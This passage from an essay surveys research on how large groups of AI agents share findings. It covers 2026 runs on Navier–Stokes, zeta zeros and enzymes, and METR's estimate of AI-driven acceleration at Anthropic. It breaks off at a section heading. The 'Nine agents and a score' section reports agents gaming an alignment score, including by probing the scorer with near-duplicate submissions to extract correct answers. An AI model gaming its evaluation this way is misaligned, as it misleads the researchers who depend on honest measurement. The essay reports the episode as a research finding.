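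Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found the same pattern when they reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. The original success rates were 50 per cent for the old method and 50.1 for the new, a difference so small that learning is very hard. With ten researchers making 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage shrank to under two percentage points when the new method worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5. The ring also helped larger groups less. At the original 50.1 per cent, fully connected groups of 100 chose correctly in 99.12 per cent of simulations and rings of 100 in all of them. The fully connected groups took 20 rounds on average and the rings took 1,977. If each round were a six-hour experiment, the fully connected groups would take five days and the rings sixteen months, and thinking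 faster would not shorten either.

As Rosenstock and colleagues point out, cutting communication is an odd way to deal with a shortage of evidence. The group could pool all its data and have some members keep testing the method that looks worse, or demand more data before anyone drops a method. Human scientists mostly choose their own projects, so getting some of them to do this takes incentives like those Kitcher described. A company can instruct a tenth of its AI copies to keep working on the unpopular method, whatever they conclude about it. For AI researchers, the Zollman effect is therefore a weak argument against sharing results, but a good one against letting every agent work on whichever method it thinks is best.

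### Copying on a rugged landscape

Research usually offers more than two options. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated agents searching a landscape in which each position is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. If the landscape has many hills, a well-connected group can settle on the first decent one while a less connected group keeps exploring. But when Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran a similar search with groups of sixteen people in 2012, groups with shorter paths between members scored higher. Mason and Watts thought this was because people copy each other only partly and inaccurately, which preserves some variety.

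AI agents copy each other more than people do. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) gave the same kind of task to sixteen copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Each copy picked a point on a grid, saw its own payoff and those of three neighbours, and picked again, for fifteen rounds. Of 7,680 opening moves, 7,677 were the exact centre of the grid. In later rounds the copies chose a point close to a neighbour's last choice 77 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for people. By the end their choices were two or three squares apart on average, while people's were still ten apart.

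Adding a sentence that told each copy to make its first choice at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100, while the choice among eight communication networks made a difference of less than three points. This is one model playing a simple game, but it suggests that varying where copies start is a higher priority than choosing who talks to whom. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI agents, reports that imperfect copying slows convergence and preserves exploration. An agent that received another's internal state directly would have far less room for helpful copying errors.

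In 2009, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon used a simulation to ask whether a research community needs different temperaments. Followers moved towards approaches that others had found fruitful, and mavericks avoided anything that others had tried. Mavericks made far more progress, and adding some to a population of followers helped. But in 2015, Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson traced the case for mixing the two types to errors in the original work, and showed that seeking novelty is not always the best strategy. Johanna Thoma objected the same year that the model, taken at face value, implies that a population should consist entirely of mavericks. In her own version a mixture did best, provided that scientists could move to distant topics and knew about work unlike their own. The need to know about such work is an argument for sharing. Asaria and colleagues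 treat the right mix as an open question, which a population of AI agents could help to settle because its designers can vary the proportions.

### Ten thousand copies, ten opinions

Suppose N researchers each estimate how promising an experiment is. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. Independent researchers would have managed σ²/N. Setting these equal gives the number of independent researchers that the group is worth:

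N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten thousand copies whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent copies (10,000/1,000.9). Adding copies never raises this number above 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors.

| Copies | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |

At r = 0.1, going from ten thousand copies to twenty thousand adds less than a hundredth of an independent researcher. Splitting the original ten thousand evenly between two models whose errors were unrelated would double the total, to about twenty. The formula applies to averaged judgements, such as which of fifty projects should get computing power. It matters less for work that a computer can check, such as a formal proof, because one success among ten thousand attempts is enough. Even then, every attempt will fail if success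 depends on an approach that all the copies overlook.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses this formula to measure groups of up to thirty copies, mostly of small open models. On hard arithmetic problems, thirty copies that reconsidered their answers alone produced about as much variety as six independent agents, while thirty that read one another's answers produced as much as 1.8. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, thirty debating copies were no more varied than a single one, but there the copies agreed almost completely before the debate began. Debate made individual copies more accurate. Reading irrelevant answers to other questions also improved accuracy, by about as much on the arithmetic problems, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from reconsidering. Of the changes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different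 families of models raised the ceiling on variety.

The same thing happens when agents invent research projects. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed more than 10,000 research proposals that groups of agents wrote after discussion. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the number of distinct ideas per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so a group of seven had 3.3 distinct ideas in total, compared with 3.1 for a group of three. Groups of agents playing junior researchers wrote more varied proposals than groups playing experts from different fields, but an AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher.

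Giving each copy its own memory is one way to lower r. Two copies that have spent a month on different problems have seen different evidence and may make different mistakes. If they then share everything they know, they have the same evidence again, and r goes back up.

### What coordination costs

Sharing takes effort even when it doesn't reduce variety. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same computing budget for each. On financial analysis, which splits into separate searches, the best kind of team scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed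 the stone and finished. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every member could already see.

Coordination overhead, relative to one agent working alone, was 58 per cent for teams whose members never spoke to each other, 263 per cent for teams that debated, and 515 per cent for teams with both a coordinator and side conversations. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks alone, which is discouraging for a scenario whose agents are all excellent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams of around eight use the fewest tokens per agent when building applications.

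Errors are the other drawback. From the extra work visible in the agents' records, Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of separate agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. The proportion of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The 17.2-fold estimate is for the teams that communicated least, whose results went into the final answer unchecked, so it supports checking results rather than communicating less. Results in a shared archive need checking too. Some of the papers that Schmidgall and Moor's laboratories wrote contained invented results, and the two researchers had to verify the scores by hand.

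### Sharing later

A group can also delay sharing its results. Suppose Zollman's four researchers each go by their own results for two rounds and then pool their evidence. The chance that all four have abandoned the better treatment by that point is about 10 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent if they pool after every round. But when the early results are good, the delay keeps A and B on the worse treatment for a second round, though they would otherwise have switched after the first.

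An experiment with people gave a similar result. In 2018, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and Lazer had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of cities. Groups that never saw each other's answers found the best route more often than groups that saw them constantly, but their average solutions were worse. Groups that saw each other's answers only now and then did well on both measures.

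Several systems for AI agents build in such a delay. Chen and colleagues had agents either write their first proposals without seeing anyone else's, which gave the most varied start, or discuss them in separate subgroups, which kept criticism going longest. Neither method is certain to help, and with the reasoning model o1-mini, subgroups appeared to reduce variety. Asaria and colleagues' Research City holds conferences at intervals so that its laboratories can test different approaches before everyone sees which is ahead. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, which makes agents keep to their own research direction for a minimum period.

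The best length for the delay depends more on how long experiments take than on how fast the agents think. An agent working at thirty times human speed does almost eleven years of full-time work in a month of isolation, but it can run only 120 six-hour experiments in sequence in that time. Once agents run out of new data, they mostly elaborate on what they already believe, so isolating them longer does little good.

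A population that shares everything should also keep its earlier proposals. In *The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teams of five copies of a small model searched for the formulas behind scientific data. When the final answer could be anything the team had ever proposed, teams that shared everything did about as well as teams that shared nothing. When the answer had to come from the last round, the sharing teams did worse on average, mainly because they did much worse on a minority of problems. They seem to have had good ideas and then moved away from them, though the model was weak, and even the best arrangement beat a constant guess on only 38 of 100 problems.

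A company can save an AI researcher's notes before a conference and use them afterwards to start a second copy of the agent. That copy continues the work without knowing what was shared at the conference, which a human scientist who attended could not do. The notes take up almost no storage, but the second copy needs its own share of the computing power for experiments.

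## What have large groups of AI researchers done so far?

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run of September 2026 kept its groups of agents apart at first and passed ideas between them later, in line with the research on delayed sharing. Other groups of six to about ten thousand AI agents also did research in 2026. The agents in all of these runs communicated in text, so no run tested the whole scenario.

### Ten thousand agents on one theorem

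The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Proving version A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They ran on an internal model that was stronger than GPT-6 Astra and still in training, and OpenAI switched them to a newer version partway through.

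OpenAI started on 1 September with every open Millennium Prize problem and a few easier questions. One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled it in about 50 hours by showing that such a fluid can break down with no outside force. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler result in their prompts. Later it used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and shared them with the groups in new prompts. A group that had received such a prompt, with about 10,000 agents working at once, proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

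People chose the problems and decided when to concentrate on one of them and when the groups should learn from each other. The mathematical ideas in the later prompts came from the agents' own intermediate results.

Agents sent 2.7 million messages to others in their group while solving Navier–Stokes, about 270 per agent, or one every 20 minutes. For every message they sent, they wrote about 48,000 tokens in total, or 36,000 words. If a message averaged 500 tokens, which is a guess, messages made up about 1 per cent of what the agents wrote, and sending them instantly as internal numbers instead of text would have saved almost no writing time. At that length, the messages would total 1.35 billion tokens, over a thousand times what fits in a million-token context. Each agent can have read only a small part of what its group wrote, but OpenAI has not described which agents received which messages.

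OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

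### What the Navier–Stokes agents started from

The agents built on work by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Both OpenAI and a rival team relied heavily on it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. By stacking infinitely many well-behaved layers, the mathematicians had built solutions that break down, but the outside force this required was too irregular to satisfy the rules of the prize problem. The remaining step was to find a version with a smooth force, and both AI-assisted teams appear to have done so for the equations they studied.

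The rivals were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in his spare time. They had been using several companies' models, including OpenAI's, for about a year. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI began its run after hearing rumours that it later traced to this work. Buckmaster wrote that "almost nobody" else was pursuing the approach that OpenAI's proof took, and he appeared to suggest that the company's researchers or agents might have benefited from what he and Alpöge had done with its models. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It acknowledges that they were first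 to prove the Euler result with an outside force, and notes that its own Euler result involves no such force.

The two sides also disagreed over authorship. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Buckmaster said OpenAI had offered to let him write the paper on the full result if he acknowledged that its model had solved the problem, but without Alpöge as a co-author. Many mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had raced one of their colleagues.

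The rumour affects how to weigh the evidence as well as who gets credit. Someone who hears that a famous problem has been solved learns that current tools can solve it, which is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it. But OpenAI did not know which problems had been solved, and it gave its agents both sides of the question. The published work from Madrid, which any competent group of agents could read, was probably a larger head start.

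### Sixty subagents and a brief that led nowhere

Anthropic's run on the Riemann zeta function, a month earlier, used about 1/4,000 as many tokens and left a much fuller record. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that certain zeros of this function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed, all lie on a single line. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving it. By Anthropic's account, Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (agents that another agent starts and instructs). Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

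The attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis failed, but it raised the share of zeros proved to be on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces the work of one subagent, called E2. The Claude instance in charge had read the results of earlier subagents, listed seven new directions, and assigned four of them to subagents, each with a written brief. E2's brief was to limit the number of zeros off the line by counting the negative directions of a mathematical form. E2 spent seven minutes reading files left by three earlier subagents. After 50 minutes it concluded that the count would be zero in every range it could compute, so the approach in its brief was useless. Ninety minutes later, it wrote out a different argument, which counted the positive directions of the same form and showed that at least half of the zeros were on the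 line.

E2 reported the result as partial and asked for referees. It had listed the ways the result might be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new", and the Claude in charge also expected an error. A follow-up run the next morning raised the figure from one half to two thirds.

Subagents in this run shared ideas through a central coordinator. Each received a brief of about 6,000 characters, read its predecessors' files and sent back a report. This limited communication, but it isn't clear that more would have helped, since the breakthrough came when subagent E2 abandoned the idea it had received. Other subagents then searched for counterexamples, checked 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and proved it again from scratch. In *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Alpöge and Furman (2026) credit Claude with discovering and writing the argument, which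 they verified.

Mathematicians soon simplified the proof. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, reached the same bounds by a conceptually simpler route and added two new estimates. In November, *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026) derived the main bound from two older papers and raised the question of whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude. If so, nobody had made the connection in all that time. A group of agents that can read widely and try hundreds of combinations is well suited to finding such gaps. The proof is weaker evidence that agents can invent methods that can't be assembled from existing results.

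### An odd pattern among 200,000 enzymes

Biological findings can't be verified with a proof checker, and Anthropic used its agents differently in its search for new enzymes. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and some bacteria use them against viruses. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how copies of Claude surveyed the genes for these enzymes across 1.9 billion protein clusters. According to Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 enzymes in 21 hours, using 210 million tokens. They picked out about 3,500 candidates and then narrowed those to 20.

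One agent, reading raw DNA, noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme that biologists had already identified. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature and filed a report for human review. The enzyme, a partner gene and a row of units about 200 DNA letters long form a system found in very large viruses that infect bacteria. The row resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Data from infected bacteria showed that the row produces a series of separate short RNAs, but the system's function is still unknown.

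Each agent used about 220,000 tokens on average. At the pace of the Navier–Stokes agents, writing that much would take roughly an hour and a half, so the search looks more like a very large number of short inspections than 950 researchers working for 21 hours. Anthropic compared the search with weeks or months of an experienced scientist's time. The time saved came mostly from dividing the job, and the published descriptions don't indicate that the agents needed to discuss anything with one another.

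Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the human contribution as "only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists asked for interesting examples and supplied five known enzymes to start from, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). People also did the laboratory work afterwards. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the molecular biologist Ilya Finkelstein pointed out that four of the six researchers on the preprint were senior specialists in the field.

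Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had studied the same systems for four years without publishing. He had also shared drafts and data about them with Claude. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot read them, and that it knows of no earlier publication. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, but thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more human knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. If Anthropic is right, the coincidence is evidence for the method, since the agents found in a day something that specialists had thought worth years of study. Anthropic has not published the exact prompts, which would help show how much direction the agents had.

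### Nine agents and a score

The smallest of Anthropic's runs is the most useful for studying how a group works, because it compared different ways of organising one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. If people one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, they will sometimes give those systems wrong feedback. The experiment imitates this by training a strong model on the imperfect answers of a weak one. The score measures how much of the gap between them the strong model recovers:

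(accuracy after training on the weak model's answers − the weak model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct answers − the weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75 per cent with the weak model's answers, it gains 15 of the possible 20 points over the weak model, for a score of 0.75.

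Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat responses, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. They worked in separate sandboxes, posted findings to a shared forum and stored code where the others could copy it. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they worked 800 hours in total, about seven times as many as two people working eight-hour days for a week, and they could invent new methods as well as tune existing ones.

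They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On maths questions, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct, which made the weak model's answers unnecessary.
- On programming questions, agents wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked. One also grouped the solutions by which model had written them and learned which groups were more often right.
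- An agent could train the same method from many random starting points, keep whichever scored best, and use that model to train the next.
- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the higher score revealed which answer was right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

Wen and colleagues fixed the loopholes they found, but the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers concede that unlimited scoring made their test more like practice material, so 0.97 is probably too high. But some of the improvement was real, because the best method also worked on maths and programming data that the agents had not used to develop it. Another method worked on maths but failed on programming. When the researchers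 tried one of the strongest methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

One team of nine agents started with a different, loosely worded research direction for each agent, and another team started with none. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The agents without them soon converged on a few approaches, especially training the strong model on its own predictions. Loose directions also worked better than detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance, many of which sounded sensible but failed when tried. In preliminary tests, agents did worse when they followed a fixed sequence of research steps than when they chose their own.

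Those tests also compared ways to share findings. Agents did best when the software copied all findings into their own workspace, where they could browse them. When they had to query a database, they searched by keyword and missed results they would not have thought to look for. This is a point in favour of sharing widely, provided the agents start on different paths.

### Research without a score

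Most research has no score to improve and no proof to check. To test whether agents could still make progress, Du and Chung gave them the questions behind three recent machine learning conference papers and withheld the answers. One question was whether an AI system trained to play a box-pushing game forms internal plans. Their system, Station, ran six agents, three on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Over 300 rounds, without human intervention, the agents chose their own directions, ran experiments, exchanged messages and published papers that the others could read. A supervising agent held them to their proposals, and every 50 rounds each agent had to reconsider whether its work would interest a human researcher.

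Du and Chung divided each original paper into about ten findings and counted how many the agents rediscovered with evidence. Station averaged 62.7 per cent. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one central agent delegates tasks to others, averaged 15.4 per cent, and AI Scientist-v2, another centrally directed system, averaged between 14.4 and 20.6 per cent, depending on the model. All three systems had the same total time for experiments. Station's results varied by topic, from 75.8 per cent on the box-pushing game to 41.9 per cent on how a type of neural network keeps track of time. It did best at describing patterns and worst at explaining them. In the box-pushing game, for example, its agents found the internal plans but missed that the system they were studying plans both forwards and backwards.

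Station differed from its rivals in several ways at once, so its better results don't show that independence beats central control. It mixed three companies' models, while most rival setups used one. It also had the supervisor and the periodic reviews. Removing both lowered its result on the game from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent, still about three times the best rival's 19.2. The rest of the gap could come from the mixture of models, the common archive, the agents' freedom or something else.

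Asaria and colleagues have gone furthest in building institutions for agents. In Research City, a few hundred agents serve as principal investigators, each with its own identity, research approach and record. A person, the "mayor", announces a topic and a budget but assigns no tasks. Each investigator writes a proposal or explains why the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges score the proposals, and the winners get computing power and direct about a hundred agents each. By the time of the paper, about 150 proposals had led to a few tens of funded projects. Research City's total of ten thousand researchers includes everyone who has ever worked there, so it is much smaller than OpenAI's group of ten thousand agents running at once.

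The mayor asked only for better ways to train language models. The laboratories turned to growing a large model out of a smaller trained one, but an early result left open whether the computing power used to train the small model should count towards the total. Another laboratory repeated the experiment with that computing power included and reported that the grown model reached the same quality with about 30 per cent less in total. It trained each version three times, and the variation between runs was nearly a hundred times smaller than the gap between versions. Several other laboratories tested the same claim and did not all agree, so the mayor has funded a new round to settle it. Repeated runs by one laboratory do not help resolve the disagreement if it comes from how each laboratory set up the test.

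In Research City, an agent also mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work. It had seen the experiment in the list of jobs on the shared computers, and it cited the results. Human institutions rarely have this problem, but it can happen to researchers who know their past only from records.

The Purdue chemical engineers Gusev and Bernal Neira imposed almost no organisation on their agents. They gave them a topic or a whole field, a folder of papers and an instruction to keep making useful progress, but no scientific ideas. New agents with no memory of the work reviewed each result. The engineers ran thousands of subagents on one computer over a few weeks, mostly using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Most of that time was spent waiting for usage limits to reset. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the same use would have cost more than $15,000 at metered prices.

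The agents produced 45 potential papers, 22 of them complete drafts, and proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments. One draft disproves a published conjecture in optimisation, with a computer-checked proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the small part of the output they have checked. They judge most of the output solid work of ordinary importance. They roughly estimate that writing a paper took more tokens than getting the results in it. This is partly because they had five fresh agents review each stage, but it suggests that explaining a result in full can take far more tokens than the short messages of the Navier–Stokes agents would imply.

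They had earlier spent months building tools that guided agents step by step, without getting substantial results. They now think the structure held the models back. But they changed the models as well as the method, so much of the improvement may come from better models.

### How the runs compare with the scenario

The table shows how well each run matches the scenario's three properties. "Partly" under memory means agents had separate contexts or records for a while.

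| Run | Speed | Individual memory | Direct communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, about 10,000 agents | Yes: 88 hours | Partly: separate contexts during the run | No: text messages and prompts |
| Zeta zeros, about 60 subagents | Yes: a day and a half | Partly: one subagent ran for under four hours and left files | No: briefs, files and reports |
| Enzyme search, about 950 agents | Yes: 21 hours, mostly through division of the work | No sign of it | No: written reports |
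| Weak-to-strong training, 9 agents | Partly: 5 days against 7 for people | Partly: own workspace and direction | No: forum and copied code |
| Station, 6 agents | Not reported | Partly: separate contexts and a common archive | No: messages and papers |
| Research City, about 10,000 in total | Not reported | Yes, in notes: each investigator keeps its own record | No: proposals and papers |
| Purdue swarms, thousands of subagents | Yes: a full set of notes in about a day | Partly: stored notes, with fresh reviewers | No: notes and drafts |

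Direct communication cannot explain any of these results. Individual memory explains little of the strongest ones, since the agents in the two mathematics runs had existed for a few days at most. The results seem to have come mainly from a strong model making many attempts, with an easy way to recognise a good one. In mathematics, other agents could look for flaws in a proof and a computer could check it. In the enzyme search, a single agent's observation was enough because people could test it in a laboratory. Variety probably helped too, and the evidence for this is better because Wen and colleagues compared teams that differed only in whether each agent had its own starting direction.

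Most of the missing comparisons are simple. Nobody has published a run in which one agent, or a hundred, used as many tokens as the ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours, against up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes, which suggests that a small group can achieve a lot. Nor has anyone repeated a large run with messages between agents switched off, or compared agents that keep their memories from one problem to the next with agents that start afresh. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared Research City with an unorganised swarm given equal computing power. They cite one small precedent, in which 16 agents organised into a research community with reviewers and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget. OpenAI is in the best position to run the first of these tests, by giving a hundred agents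 the Euler proof and seeing how far they get on Navier–Stokes.

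## How much could they speed up AI research itself?

The runs on theorems and enzymes produced knowledge about mathematics and biology, but the forecasts depend more on what AI can do for AI research, where each improvement could produce better researchers. There is now an outside estimate for one company, Anthropic, where people still direct the work and AI mostly assists them. That estimate led the *AI 2027* team to change its forecasts in November.

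### What METR measured

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. They saw internal surveys, figures on computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The statistical method uses models' results on each test to estimate both how able each model is and how hard each test is, so models that took different tests can share a scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To find an acceleration, the analyst plots the scores against time and fits two straight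 lines that meet at a chosen date. The speed-up is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first.

With the break at October 2025, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. METR's overall judgement was that the rate had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

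The ratio depends on where the analyst puts the break and which models are included. When Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in April, its scores rose 1.9 times faster after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 than before it, but 4.3 times faster if the break came at the next version, Opus 4.6. Anthropic had estimated a ratio of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

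METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which matches the 1.7-fold acceleration that *AI 2027* derived. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That leaves better ideas, better data and changes of method, and the index doesn't show whether people or AI produced them. Epoch AI found an acceleration of 90 per cent in its own index in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived, when AI did little of the research, so a new way of training models can evidently nearly double the pace by itself. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it mostly excludes that jump, but METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

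Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed from a report of about 100 pages most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that it had relied on the missing parts. It concedes that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit the evidence together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own staff disagreed, and that METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free access to their models.

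### Why "12 times as productive" is weak evidence

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had answered with little thought and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had objected to the sample size, coarse questions and framing of an earlier survey at Anthropic.

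People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so we can infer little about their current effect from the 19 per cent figure, but people may well still misjudge it.

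Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview last spring. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives one natural reading of that figure, which is that the company would be equally happy if it lost all AI assistance and every technical employee instead did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely. Employees may instead have been thinking of the tasks they hand to AI, some of which they would never have done by hand. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a small tool that would take a person two days, it saves those two days only if someone would otherwise have built the tool.

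An estimate based on code output falls in between. Anthropic reported that its contributors now merge about eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July that under standard economic assumptions this implies researchers are more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. If coding took half of people's time and the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double code output, so an eightfold rise is evidence against such a strict bottleneck. But one person who replied to Kwa said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often, which would mean much of the extra code adds little.

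Informed outsiders had guessed at smaller speed-ups than METR found. A spring 2026 post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

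### What Anthropic says about itself

In September Anthropic published an automation index for its own laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reported that since August Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work and taken some part in more than 90 per cent. The gap between those two figures is consistent with METR's finding that the speed-up comes mainly from assistance. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Extrapolation is a poor guide here because the tasks that AI takes over last are presumably the hardest.

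Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR for the company in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster.

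Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this situation. An earlier version defined it as the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", according to Anthropic's own summary. Before its stock market listing, the company warned investors that it might soon reach the threshold, though none of its current models had, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. On 10 November it amended the filing and announced that it had reached the threshold. It said it based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. The announcement is therefore mostly a forecast, though the people making it can see the data that METR could not publish.

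On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released figures showing that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. Kaplan also compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a much better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. So later training can raise capability a good deal without a better base model. Kaplan still described computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

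### When progress would feed itself

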